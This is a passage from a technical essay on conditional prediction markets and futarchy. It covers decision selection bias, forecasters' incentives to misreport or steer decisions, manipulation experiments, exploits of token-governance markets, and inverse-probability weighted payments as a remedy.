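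An example with three possible share prices under the present chief executive is enough to reproduce this. Suppose the shares would certainly be worth $100 under a successor. Under the present chief executive they will be worth $60, $80 or $140, with equal chances, and the board knows which.

| | Value if dismissed | Value if kept | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad case | $100 | $60 | Dismiss |
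| Middling case | $100 | $80 | Dismiss |
| Good case | $100 | $140 | Keep |
| Plain average | $100 | $93 | |
| Conditional price | $100 | $140 | |

Dismissal is better by $7 on average, but the conditional price is $40 higher for keeping the chief executive. The board in this example knows the answer and doesn't need the prices. The prices mislead outsiders, such as shareholders deciding whether to campaign for a dismissal.

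Hanson chose the oval in the diagram as a worst case. He also drew a range of others, and the advice was right in most of them. This is fairly weak evidence about real boards, because nobody knows which ovals describe them. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that no board could know the exact point. Hanson conceded that the model assumes more knowledge than is plausible, which if anything suggests that the bias is usually smaller than the diagram shows. Another reader said the argument shows that futarchy has a flaw, but not how large it is. A third asked whether Hanson was assuming that nobody designs proposals to exploit the flaw. Even if the bias rarely reverses the advice, it can still distort the estimated size of the benefit, which a board needs to know if a dismissal would cost $50 million in severance pay.

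### Betting on a later price

In January 2026, Hanson added a note to the post about a possible solution from Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander proposes a second layer of markets, where people bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision.

In one example, a Democratic win in a US election would add 3 percentage points more to GDP than a Republican win, whatever else happens. There is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before the election, which would help the economy and improve the Republicans' chances of winning.

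| | Chance | GDP gain if Democrats win | GDP gain if Republicans win | Chance that Democrats win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 10% |

Ordinary conditional markets would show a gain of 5.31% under the Democrats and 3.88% under the Republicans. The difference of 1.44 points is less than half the true effect of 3 points, because a Republican victory is evidence of oil. By the eve of the election, everyone will know whether there is oil, so the Democrats' conditional price will be either 5% or 10%. Bets made today on that price should average 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25%. The same calculation for the Republicans gives 3.25%, so the difference is 3 points, which matches the true effect.

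The method works because it averages over the possible states of the world, weighting each by its probability as the causal formula requires, and nobody has to list the relevant factors in advance. Alexander wondered whether it would still work if there were interactions, for example if the Democrats managed booms better and the Republicans managed slumps better. It does, since the formula allows the effect to differ from state to state. The second layer also avoids the weak incentives that bettors have in unlikely branches, because all its bets settle on the eve of the election, whoever wins.

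Astral Codex Ten admits that the method misses anything that affects the vote and is still hidden on the last day. Alexander's example is a quietly improving economy in which each voter notices only their own good fortune and leans Republican because of it. Rare conditions pose a bigger difficulty, because the first layer still consists of called-off bets. If one candidate has a 2% chance on the last day, few traders will bother to correct that candidate's conditional price, and the second layer will predict the uncorrected price. In the two-coin market, bets on the price after the reveal should average 59 cents for B, but only if the price of an all-tails coin falls to zero. If it settled at 30 cents because everyone expected refunds, the bets would average 71 cents.

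### Whether markets create the bias themselves

In all these examples the misleading information comes from outside the market. Rasmont, a critic of futarchy, argues that traders' beliefs about each other can be enough to produce it.

Suppose someone proposes building a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, as a monument to prosperity. It would make the country slightly worse off. But if traders believe that a market would approve the bull only when the economy was strong, they will bid up the ticket on approval, which makes approval more likely. The opposite happens with a bailout. Traders bid down the ticket on approval because approving a bailout suggests that a crisis is coming.

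In Rasmont's model, times are either good or bad, and the gap in welfare between them is W. The policy changes welfare by τ (tau), which for simplicity can be the same in both states. The difference between the two conditional prices is then

W × [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)] + τ.

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, good times raise welfare by W = 1, and the bull lowers it by 0.1. The market approves the bull 80% of the time in good times and 20% of the time in bad. By Bayes' rule, times are good in 80% of approvals and 20% of rejections. The price conditional on approval is therefore higher than the price conditional on rejection by 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.5, even though the bull's true effect is −0.1.

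The bias shrinks as traders become more certain about the state of the economy. If they put the chance of good times at 95%, the difference falls to +0.06, and at 99% it is −0.06, which has the right sign. Rasmont concludes that futarchy does worst when information is scattered and uncertain, which is when a market would be most useful.

However, the 80% and 20% figures are assumptions, and they fit badly with a market that decides by price. If bad times are worth 0 and good times 1, the ticket on approval costs 0.70 and the ticket on rejection 0.20. A market that closes at those prices approves the bull in both good and bad times. Approval then carries no information about the economy, so the ticket on approval is worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40, and anyone who sells it at 0.70 can expect to make money. For approval to track the economy, news about the economy has to reach the market after these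 prices form and before the close, as in Hanson's sequence.

A weaker form of Rasmont's claim survives this. Suppose traders correct the approval ticket to 0.40 but still believe that only a desperate country would reject a bull, so they leave the rejection ticket at 0.20. The organizer then builds the bull and refunds every bet on rejection. The false belief can persist because nobody finds out that the rejection ticket was worth 0.50. A trader with enough money could correct it by bidding rejection up past 0.40. That would cause the rejection, and the trader would hold tickets worth 0.50 that had cost between 0.20 and a little over 0.40. But the trader would have to recognize that the belief was false, outbid everyone who still held it, and wait for settlement. Self-fulfilling beliefs of this kind therefore look possible, but they don't look like the normal outcome that Rasmont expects.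 Hanson hopes to run laboratory experiments on ways of reading a decision from such prices.

### Wrong prices and right choices

Some defenders of futarchy accept that the prices of unlikely options are unreliable but argue that this doesn't matter. For example, a market might choose a cancer patient's treatment, with amputating the left leg as one option. There is a 1% chance that upcoming scans will show amputation to be best. The ticket on amputation can trade far above the expected benefit of amputating today, because buyers get refunds unless the scans favor it. But a trader who pushed the ticket into first place before the scans would cause the amputation and be left with an overpriced ticket and no refund. On this view, no sensible person bids an option into first place without believing in it, so the market still picks the right treatment.

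The argument holds for the trader who makes the last bid before a known deadline, since nobody can learn more before the choice. The markup is not justified if all the traders know equally little about coin B and no reveal is coming, because they have no reason to expect a refund when B is bad. In that case, nobody should pay more than 59 cents.

The defence fails when the deadline is uncertain. In the market with the daily draw, B has the highest price, 74 cents, before anyone knows whether it is all heads, and its buyers are behaving sensibly. Flipping B lowers the organizer's chance of heads by only one percentage point, because Dynomight set the coins' chances so close together. If h is the chance that B is all heads, its price before the reveal is 2h/(1 + h), which exceeds 60 cents whenever h is above 43%. The organizer could therefore end up flipping a coin with a 43% chance of heads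 instead of one with a 60% chance. The defence also doesn't help a sponsor who wants a number, for instance to compare an option's benefit with its cost.

### A checklist

Most of these checks need no market and apply equally to a forecast from one expert or from an AI system.

1. Write down the likeliest ways for the condition to come about, and what each would reveal. If a candidate would withdraw only after a scandal, the forecast describes a party recovering from a scandal.

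2. Put the forecast, the decision and any expected news in order of date. If news is due between the forecast and the decision, get a new forecast after the news, or ask now what that later forecast will be.

3. Find out what the decision makers know or intend that the forecasters don't. If they won't disclose it or trade on it, treat the forecast as a prediction about the kind of situation in which they would act.

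4. Ask for a forecast of something that the decision can't change, such as last quarter's unpublished sales, in each branch. The two answers should match. In the example of the 1,000 firms, forecasters would say that 80% of the firms that dismiss are already in trouble, against 5% of the firms that don't. The same question could help to show whether FutureSearch's AI forecaster expected lower share prices at all eight companies because dismissals do harm or because they signal trouble.

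5. Suppose that the option has no effect at all, and work out what the conditional forecasts would be. Anders_H built the election example as a test of this kind. If the forecasts would still differ, they are biased.

6. Estimate the size of the bias by multiplying the gap between good and bad situations by the difference in how common good ones are in each branch. For the 1,000 firms, sound companies that keep their chief executive are 25 points likelier to beat $100 than troubled ones, and they make up 20% of the firms that dismiss and 95% of those that don't. That gives 25 × (0.20 − 0.95), or about −19 points. The dismissal ticket is only 17 points cheaper than the other, so hidden trouble more than accounts for the difference.

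7. For called-off bets, ask whether a refund is likelier if the option turns out to be bad. If it is, expect the price to be too high, and use c to estimate by how much.

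## Checking whether forecasters can steer the decision

Prices in the two-coin market could be misleading even if every trader was honest. When a sponsor acts on forecasts, a forecaster can also sometimes profit from lying. Someone who understates an option's prospects may stop the sponsor from trying it, and then there will be no result to expose the lie.

### One expert and two treatments

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formally analyzed this problem in 2010. They considered a decision maker who asks one expert about every option and always takes the option with the highest forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts their example to the Brier score. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two treatments. The standard one has a 50% chance of curing a patient and the new one 25%, and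 only the expert knows this.

| Report for the standard treatment | Report for the new treatment | Clinic uses | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | Standard | −0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | New | −0.19 |

Even an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the true chance, and this expert can reduce it by choosing which treatment the clinic tests. The penalty is highest at 50%, so the expert does better if the clinic tests the new treatment, which fails more predictably. Lying to bring that about earns the expert about 6 cents on a one-dollar prize and halves the patient's chance of a cure.

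The incentive is stronger if the bad option is worse. If the new treatment never worked, the expert could report 1% for it and 0% for the standard one. The expected penalty would be only 0.0001, so an auditor would find the expert's record nearly perfect.

### Hiring the worse developer

In a market example from Chen and colleagues, a project manager will hire whichever of two developers looks more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. One trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

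If this trader moves A to 70% and leaves B alone, the manager hires B, cancels the trades on A and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A and cancels the trades on B. With a $10,000 Brier score, correcting A then earns the trader $100 on average (10,000 × 0.10²). If finishing on time is worth $1 million, hiring A instead of B costs the manager $100,000 on average.

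This is risky if other traders can respond. Suppose the trader pushes B to 69% and somebody moves it back to 80% before the close. The manager hires B, and the trader expects to lose $121 (10,000 × 0.11²) to whoever corrected the price. So steering pays only if the trader thinks there is at least a 55% chance that nobody will reverse the push. The last trader before the close doesn't face this risk.

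Forecasters can sometimes steer a decision by correcting a price only partway, without an outright lie. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade knows that solar's true chance is one third, but gains nothing by revealing this, because the company would then choose wind, whose price was already right. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9, or about 22 cents on the dollar, under a quadratic score that pays twice as much as the Brier score. But the expert could expect to earn about 21 cents by lowering solar to 41%, still above wind, and leaving wind's price alone.

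### What the impossibility results assume

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty every trader's best choice if the sponsor always takes the option with the highest forecast, even when people trade only once and care only about their expected score. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that can give an option zero chance of being chosen. For a single expert, however, Othman and Sandholm devised payments that lead the expert to reveal the best option and its true chance of success, but not the truth about the other options.

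Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result (Theorem 2). They assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the sponsor's choice, and that the sponsor scores the forecast for the chosen option with a fixed formula. They also assume that the formula sometimes gives a better score to a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable than to a perfect forecast of something unpredictable, as the Brier score does. No such formula can guarantee honest forecasts under every decision rule, even for the option the sponsor chooses. Choosing partly at random doesn't solve this unless the scores also reflect each option's odds of being chosen.

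Suppose the new treatment is cheaper, so the clinic will use it if the forecast for it is at least 30%. An honest expert reports 25%, the clinic uses the standard treatment, and the expected penalty is 0.25. An expert who falsely reports 30% gets the clinic to use the new treatment, and the expected penalty is 0.1875 + 0.05² = 0.19. This time the false forecast is about the treatment that the clinic uses.

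### Paying for results instead of forecasts

A sponsor who mainly wants to make a good decision can buy a recommendation. Chen and colleagues (2014) suggest paying a single expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants whatever makes the most money, so the sponsor can follow the advice every time. But the expert earns the same whether they put the chance of success at 50% or 90%, so the sponsor can't rely on either number.

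The sponsor can learn more by selling the expert shares at rising prices, as Oesterheld and Conitzer propose in *Decision Scoring Rules*. Suppose the clinic offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the patient recovers. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An expert who recommends the standard treatment will buy about 50 shares, which reveals the 50% forecast, and will expect a profit of $12.25. Recommending the new treatment would bring an expected profit of only $3.

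For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to adding a bonus for success to the Brier score. With a one-dollar score and a one-dollar bonus, the expert expects $1.25 from the standard treatment and $1.06 from the new one, compared with $0.75 and $0.81 without the bonus.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if the payments must produce the right recommendation whatever the expert believes, they can reward honesty about the recommended option's expected value, but not about anything else in its range of possible outcomes, such as the chance of a particular disaster. Paying for accuracy about those other details would encourage the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict.

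Theorem 4 of Boeken and colleagues gets around this limit when the sponsor knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some amount, Δ (delta). On a scale where outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, the expert receives

value of the outcome + Δ × proper score for the chosen option's forecast.

The proper score also ranges from 0 to 1. Accuracy can therefore add at most Δ to the expert's reward, while recommending a worse option always reduces it by more than Δ.

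The sponsor has to set Δ correctly. Suppose a safe project is certain to be worth 0.50, while a risky one has a 52% chance of being worth 1 and is worth 0 otherwise. The expert forecasts whether the chosen project will be worth 1, and the sponsor scores the forecast with the Brier score. If Δ is 0.01, the expert's expected reward is 0.5275 for the risky project and 0.51 for the safe one, so the expert recommends the risky project, which is better. If the sponsor overestimates the gap and sets Δ at 0.10, the expected reward is 0.595 for the risky project and 0.60 for the safe one, so the expert recommends the safe project because it is easier to predict. A small Δ avoids this mistake but hardly rewards accuracy, since at 0.01 a 10-point forecasting error lowers the expert's expected reward by only 0.0001.

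Even with the right Δ, the sponsor can reliably learn only that the rejected options are worse than the chosen one. If the best option has a 50% chance of success, the expert can report 49% or 1% for the runner-up and receive the same payment. If a board's preferred candidate then turned down the job, the board would have no trustworthy forecast for the next candidate.

If the same choice comes up repeatedly, the sponsor can also stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating how far the forecast is from the true frequency and penalizing only that. Suppose an expert forecasts a 25% recovery rate and 8 of 20 patients recover. The squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, and subtracting 0.0126 to allow for chance leaves a penalty of 0.0099. An honest expert pays nothing on average under either treatment, so they can't gain by steering the clinic's choice, but they also have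 no financial reason to point the clinic to the better treatment.

### Forecasters who care about the choice

All these schemes assume that forecasters care only about what the sponsor pays them. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a division head whose forecast of demand determines whether a company develops a new product. Suppose development is worth $20,000 to the division head, who thinks there is a 30% chance of high demand, and the company will go ahead if the forecast is at least 40%. Overstating by 10 points costs the division head 1% of the Brier prize on average, so the prize would have to be $2 million to make honesty worthwhile. Paying the division head $20,000 if the company drops the product is cheaper. The division head is then indifferent to the decision, so an ordinary Brier score is enough to encourage an honest forecast.

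The company has to know how large the stake is. If it underestimates the stake by $5,000 and offers a $500,000 Brier prize, the division head may overstate by up to 10 percentage points (the square root of 5,000/500,000). Boutilier proves more general bounds on how far experts will misreport when the sponsor only partly knows their interests. The model also assumes that the company will learn the true demand whatever it decides, which is unlikely if it never launches the product.

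### Do traders actually steer?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested this on Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. They used two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls. Traders knew the exact contents and could trade on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. A computer then picked an urn, drew a ball from it and cancelled the trades on the other urn. In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds under one of four rules.

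| How the computer chose | Traders | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer picked the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| At random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| By lot, favoring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders sometimes steered the decision, but not very often. Teschner and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a test on the rules, and in the rounds where steering was profitable, it paid about five times as much as honesty. Even so, always choosing the higher-priced urn increased the combined pricing error on the two urns by only about 6 points, from roughly 33. Choosing at random, with better odds for the higher-priced urn, led to many more bad choices and did not reduce manipulation. But the theory requires paying traders more when the computer picks the less likely urn, and Teschner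 and colleagues don't describe doing this, so the result is weak evidence against randomizing.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Teschner and colleagues concluded that a second trader eliminated manipulation, but the experiment was too small to show this. In the rounds where traders could profit from steering the decision, always following the higher price changed the pricing error by an estimated −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0. That estimate is consistent with an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. A second trader probably still makes steering riskier.

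None of these traders cared which urn the computer picked. Teschner and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether traders with outside interests can distort prices. In one set of laboratory markets, manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, while in another they succeeded and misled observers. They also mention the American Civics Exchange, which awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed time. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to a random closing time.

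A larger field experiment suggests that traders don't reliably reverse a small change in price made by a manipulator. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 of Manifold's play-money markets to three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another, and they left the third group alone. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets fell to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or more activity, or if their question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results.

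These markets were mostly small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than about $2. A bigger push on a question that people cared about would probably attract more opposition. But the researchers bet only once in each market, while someone with a stake in a decision could keep betting. Traders who correct a price in an ordinary market can also expect to be paid, whereas in a decision market, a trader who corrects the price of an option that would otherwise be rejected is paid only if the correction changes the decision.

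### Proposers who trade on their own proposals

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, looks at organizations that decide on proposals using conditional markets in their own tokens. In its examples, a proposal passes if the token trades at least 2% higher conditional on passing than conditional on failing. It describes five ways to exploit this setup, using hypothetical numbers.

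In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting that the organization doesn't need. A token is worth $1 if the proposal fails and 98 cents if it passes. In the market conditional on passing, the proposer bids the token's price up to $1.02 and buys every token offered at that price, overpaying by 4 cents each time. If holders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer spends $400,000 to gain $1 million. The scheme loses money only if they sell more than 25 million. Many holders won't sell, because they would rather keep a slightly damaged token than have dollars. If the proposal fails, the proposer gets the money back.

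A proposer can also treat the promised work as optional. Suppose the organization will pay $300,000 for work that costs $180,000, and the proposer keeps the price up by paying 3 cents more per token than a token would be worth if the work were skipped. If opponents sell 4 million tokens, the proposer can skip the work and lose $120,000 on the tokens, which is less than the work would cost. If they sell 10 million, skipping the work would lose $300,000, so the proposer does the work, which makes the high price fair.

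Vague terms can keep opponents out of the market. In the post's example, a skeptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a secret deal is bad. Betting against the deal would earn $26,000 if it is bad but lose $60,000 if it is good, for an average loss of $8,400.

A proposer can steer the decision with a threat, without trading. For example, a supplier asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw support if the organization refuses. Traders lower the token's value conditional on the proposal failing to 96.5 cents, so a value of 99 cents conditional on it passing is enough for the proposal to pass.

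In the remaining method, a proposer deliberately exploits decision selection bias, as one of Hanson's readers had feared. For example, a proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether it will include a valuable slot with a major exchange. The campaign would lose $280,000 on average. But the proposal is more likely to pass if the slot comes through, so the price conditional on passing mostly reflects the campaign with the slot.

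One commenter thought traders would resist such schemes more strongly than the post assumes. If an organization approved one extractive proposal, others would probably follow, so holders might value the token 5% to 10% lower conditional on passing, rather than 1% or 2%. In the consulting example, an 8% discount would raise the overpayment to 10 cents a token, and selling 10 million tokens would eliminate the proposer's profit. The post's author replied that one approval doesn't necessarily make the next more likely, and that many holders might still prefer not to sell.

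The post recommends letting people who own no tokens bet against proposals, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that experts shouldn't be able to short shares in a project, because they would then profit if it went badly. Such bets bring in more money to oppose bad proposals but also give some traders a reason to want those proposals approved. The post also recommends having reviewers reject vague terms, optional delivery and threats. It concedes that dishonest reviewers could let through their own harmful proposals and block other people's.

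### Signs of steering

A sponsor can first work out what each large trader would earn under each option. An honest trader who prefers developer A might buy A and sell B, just as a manipulator would. These trades are more suspicious if the trader has much more to gain from A and stops selling B as soon as its price falls just below A's.

The sponsor should look especially closely at late trades. If a different option takes a narrow lead in the last few minutes without any news, the sponsor should compare the closing prices with the previous day's average. In a vote on a proposal, it is a warning sign if the price stays just above the threshold while one buyer absorbs heavy selling, especially if the proposal would pay that buyer.

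A sponsor with a single expert can look for excellent accuracy combined with disappointing results. The sponsor can also ask a second expert, whose pay doesn't depend on the choice, about the options the first one rated poorly. Sometimes a sponsor ends up trying a rejected option, for instance because the preferred candidate turned down the job. If rejected options regularly do better than forecast while preferred options do about as well as forecast, someone may have been deliberately underrating the rejected ones.

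## Weighting payments by the inverse of the chance of the condition

A forecaster can safely lie about an option if the sponsor will then never try it. To make such lies risky, the sponsor can choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and pay more for accuracy when an unlikely option is chosen. Chen and colleagues worked out that the sponsor should weight the payment by the inverse of the option's chance of being chosen.

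### The procedure

1. Before anyone forecasts, the sponsor announces a decision rule with full support, meaning that every option has a probability above zero. With two options, the one with the higher forecast might get 95% and the other 5%.
2. Forecasters report on every option, either in a market or one by one.
3. When forecasting closes, the sponsor works out each option's probability from the final forecasts and draws one option by lot.
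4. When the outcome is in, the sponsor calculates a proper score for the chosen option's forecast and divides it by the probability that option had in the draw. Forecasts for the other options earn nothing.

Under this rule, the division raises payments on the favorite by about 5% and multiplies payments on the other option by 20.

In the earlier project manager example, a trader could profit by correcting developer A's forecast from 60% to 70% and pushing developer B's down from 80% to 69%, so that A became the favorite. The table uses the same $10,000 Brier score to compare that lie with honestly correcting A's forecast alone.

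| How the manager chooses and pays | Expected profit from honesty | Expected profit from lying about B |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favorite, ordinary payments | $0 | $100 |
| Hires the favorite 95% of the time, ordinary payments | $5 | $89 |
| Hires the favorite 95% of the time, weighted payments | $100 | −$21 |

With weighted payments, correcting the forecast for A earns the trader $100 on average, whichever developer is the favorite. Lying about B costs the trader $121, because the manager might still hire B and would then multiply the trader's loss by 20.

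### Why the probabilities cancel

Let q_a be the probability of option a in the draw, p_a the forecaster's belief about its outcome and r_a the forecaster's report. G(p, r) is the expected score from the first section. The expected payment is

Σ q_a × (1/q_a) × G(p_a, r_a) = Σ G(p_a, r_a).

The right-hand side doesn't contain q_a, and a strictly proper score makes each term largest when r_a = p_a. This proves Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues: for any rule with full support, there are payments that make honest reporting the best strategy. A forecaster who cares only about expected money can expect to earn as much as in a set of ordinary prediction markets, one per option, that are all certain to settle.

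The cancellation removes the incentive to steer, because a forecaster can't gain by changing the probabilities. It also strengthens the weak reward for research on unlikely branches. An error of size d now costs the forecaster an average of d² per dollar of prize money, instead of q × d². The earlier example of the $50 hour of research also scaled payments by 1/q, but the sponsor had to estimate q there and now sets it.

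Traders usually can't know the final probabilities when they trade, because later trades may change them. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that traders don't need to know them, as long as they trust that the decision rule has full support. For the simpler case of a single expert, *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) defines a proper score by holding the decision rule fixed, so the expert can work out which probabilities each report would produce.

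### Why every option needs a chance

Suppose some set of final forecasts leaves option k with no chance of being chosen, and two forecasters, Ann and Ben, disagree only about k. Nothing that happens under k can affect their payments, so they expect the same payment from any report. If honesty is strictly best for Ann, she must expect a higher payment from her honest report than from Ben's. But Ben expects the same payments from the two reports as Ann does, so he would do better by copying hers. No payment formula can therefore make honesty strictly best for both.

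This is the argument behind Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues. It still allows payments that neither reward nor discourage honesty, such as a flat fee. Their Theorem 3 shows that a smooth payment formula (one differentiable in the reports) must vary inversely with the chosen option's probability. A smooth formula therefore can't give strict incentives for every option without the large multipliers.

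Dynomight's theorem about payouts rests on much the same argument. It covers any formula based on the price the buyer paid, the closing price and the outcome, provided that buyers get their money back whenever the price closes below some threshold. In the bent-coin example, the coin was equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, and a ticket was worth 60 cents if the bet stood only for the 60% coin. Suppose another buyer thinks the worse coin never lands heads. This buyer's overall estimate is 30% instead of 40%, but the ticket is still worth 60 cents because the buyer gets a refund whenever the coin is the worse one, so the difference between the two beliefs can't affect the price.

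The theorem is correct, but it assumes that a low price guarantees a refund. Suppose the organizer still flips a low-priced coin 5% of the time and multiplies the gains and losses by 20. The first buyer then breaks even at 40 cents and the second at 30 cents, matching their overall estimates.

### The two coins with a random choice

In the two-coin market, coin A has a 60% chance of heads, while coin B is either all heads (59% chance) or all tails. Suppose the organizer reveals B's nature before the close and then gives the higher-priced coin a 95% chance of being the one flipped and the other a 5% chance. B will have a 95% chance if it is all heads and a 5% chance if it is all tails. With ordinary payments, a buyer who pays x for a ticket on B breaks even when

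0.59 × 0.95 × (1 − x) = 0.41 × 0.05 × x,

which gives x = 96 cents. With weighted payments, the organizer divides the gain by 0.95 and the loss by 0.05. The equation becomes

0.59(1 − x) = 0.41x,

and x = 59 cents, which is B's true chance of heads.

Weighted payments also make it clear how far B's price should fall if B turns out to be all tails. Anyone holding a ticket then has a 5% chance of losing 20 times its price, so traders have good reason to sell until the price reaches zero. In the version with the daily draw, the organizer also wouldn't need Hanson's extra markets on waiting, because a weighted ticket on B is worth 59 cents on every day before the reveal.

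Without weights, a little randomness does very little good:

| Guaranteed chance for each coin | Price of B, ordinary payments | Price of B, weighted payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 cents | 59 cents |
| 10% | 93 cents | 59 cents |
| 25% | 81 cents | 59 cents |
| 40% | 68 cents | 59 cents |
| 50% | 59 cents | 59 cents |

To bring B down to A's price of 60 cents with ordinary payments, the organizer would have to guarantee each coin about a 49% chance, which is almost the same as ignoring the prices.

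Rasmont makes this point about the 5% of random decisions that Hanson has mentioned. Settling a fraction ε (epsilon) of all decisions by coin flip shrinks the link between the decision and the state of the economy only by the factor 1 − ε. In the bronze bull example, the two conditional prices differed by +0.50, although the bull's true effect was −0.10. Flipping a coin for 5% of decisions lowers the difference to +0.47. The difference would have the correct negative sign only if coin flips settled more than 83% of decisions.

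Boeken and colleagues find that randomizing without weighting also does little to stop steering. In their example, adapted here to the clinic with two treatments, the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 25%. A third of the time, the clinic picks a treatment by coin flip. Otherwise, it uses the new treatment only if the forecast is at most 40% for the standard one and at least 40% for the new one. An honest expert has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, while an expert who reports 40% for both treatments has an expected penalty of 0.22. Dividing each penalty by the probability that the clinic picks that treatment raises the expected penalty to 0.44 for the honest expert and 0.47 for the one who lies.

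So Rasmont is right about ordinary payments. But Theorem 1 is a counterexample to Rasmont's further conclusion that no payout structure can both reward causal knowledge and let a sponsor act on it. Weighted payments reward forecasters for reporting the causal probability of every option, and the sponsor can follow their advice 95% of the time.

### What the multipliers cost

Some of the cost comes from the draw itself, since, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, the sponsor must sometimes take an option that the forecasts rate as worse. The rest of it comes from the size of the payments. If s is the unweighted score for an option with probability q, the weighted payment has a variance of

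(average of s²)/q − (average of s)²,

which grows roughly as 1/q. For a forecast whose unweighted score is always $100:

| Option's probability | Payment if the lot picks it | Average payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 20% | $500 | $100 | $200 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $100 | $436 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $995 |

Real forecasts are riskier because the score also depends on the outcome. The trader who moves developer A from 60% to 70% has a 95% chance of earning nothing, a 3.5% chance of winning $14,000 and a 1.5% chance of losing $26,000. The average profit is $100 and the standard deviation is about $4,100.

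The trader must also deposit the $26,000. At 4% interest, a year's wait would cost $1,040, ten times the expected profit. An early decision reduces this cost, as it does with called-off bets. If the manager makes the draw as soon as forecasting closes and the project takes a year, the expected interest falls to 5% of $1,040, or $52.

For a correction of a given size, the most the sponsor could owe grows without limit as the option's probability approaches zero. A rule can give every option a positive probability and still be unaffordable, for example if it keeps lowering the worst option's probability as that option's forecast gets worse. The sponsor therefore needs to set a minimum probability for each option.

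### Setting the minimum from a budget

Chen and colleagues call their solution approx-max, because it comes as close as the budget allows to always choosing the best option. The minimum probability for option a is

largest unweighted payment that option a could trigger ÷ budget.

If these minimums add up to more than 100%, the sponsor can't afford the market. Otherwise the sponsor gives all the remaining probability to the favorite.

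Suppose the manager's market opened at 50% for both developers and closed at 70% for A and 80% for B. With a $10,000 Brier score, the manager owes traders $1,600 before weighting if A finishes on time (10,000 × (0.50² − 0.30²)) and $2,100 if B does. Traders owe the manager money if the chosen developer is late.

| Budget | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Chance of hiring A | Chance of hiring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
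| $3,000 | 53% | 70% | Not affordable | Not affordable |
| $5,000 | 32% | 42% | 32% | 68% |
| $20,000 | 8% | 10.5% | 8% | 92% |
| $100,000 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

If the closing forecasts are right, the manager pays traders $1,300 on average in each affordable row. A bigger budget lets the manager hire the worse developer less often without raising that average, but the manager has to be able to pay out the whole budget if A gets the job and finishes on time.

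The manager has to promise the budget before seeing the closing forecasts, and either forecast could end at 0% or 100%, which would trigger an unweighted payment of up to $2,500. Guaranteeing the payments therefore takes a budget of at least $5,000 for two options, or $25,000 for ten. The formula gives an option a minimum chance of zero if its forecast ends exactly where it opened. A small extra floor, such as 1%, ensures that every option has some chance of being chosen.

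### Where the method can fail

Theorem 1 assumes that forecasters care only about their average winnings. Suppose a trader has $50,000 and values money logarithmically, so a 10% loss hurts slightly more than a 10% gain helps. In an ordinary $10,000 Brier market, this trader would move the forecast for developer A from 60% to about 69%, close to their actual belief of 70%. With payments 20 times as large, the trader would stop at about 63.5%. Weighted forecasts for unlikely options are therefore likely to stay too close to the market's opening forecast. Risk-averse traders may also try to steer the decision again, because they prefer a small, likely payment to a large, unlikely one with the same average.

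With a single expert, the sponsor can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, a technique from experimental economics. Suppose the expert's score is between 0 and 1 and every option has at least a 5% chance of being picked. If the random draw picks an option that had probability q, the expert wins the prize with probability score × 0.05/q. The expert either wins the prize or doesn't, so attitudes to risk shouldn't matter. But the expert's overall chance of winning is at most 5% times the number of options, so the prize has to be large to pay for much work.

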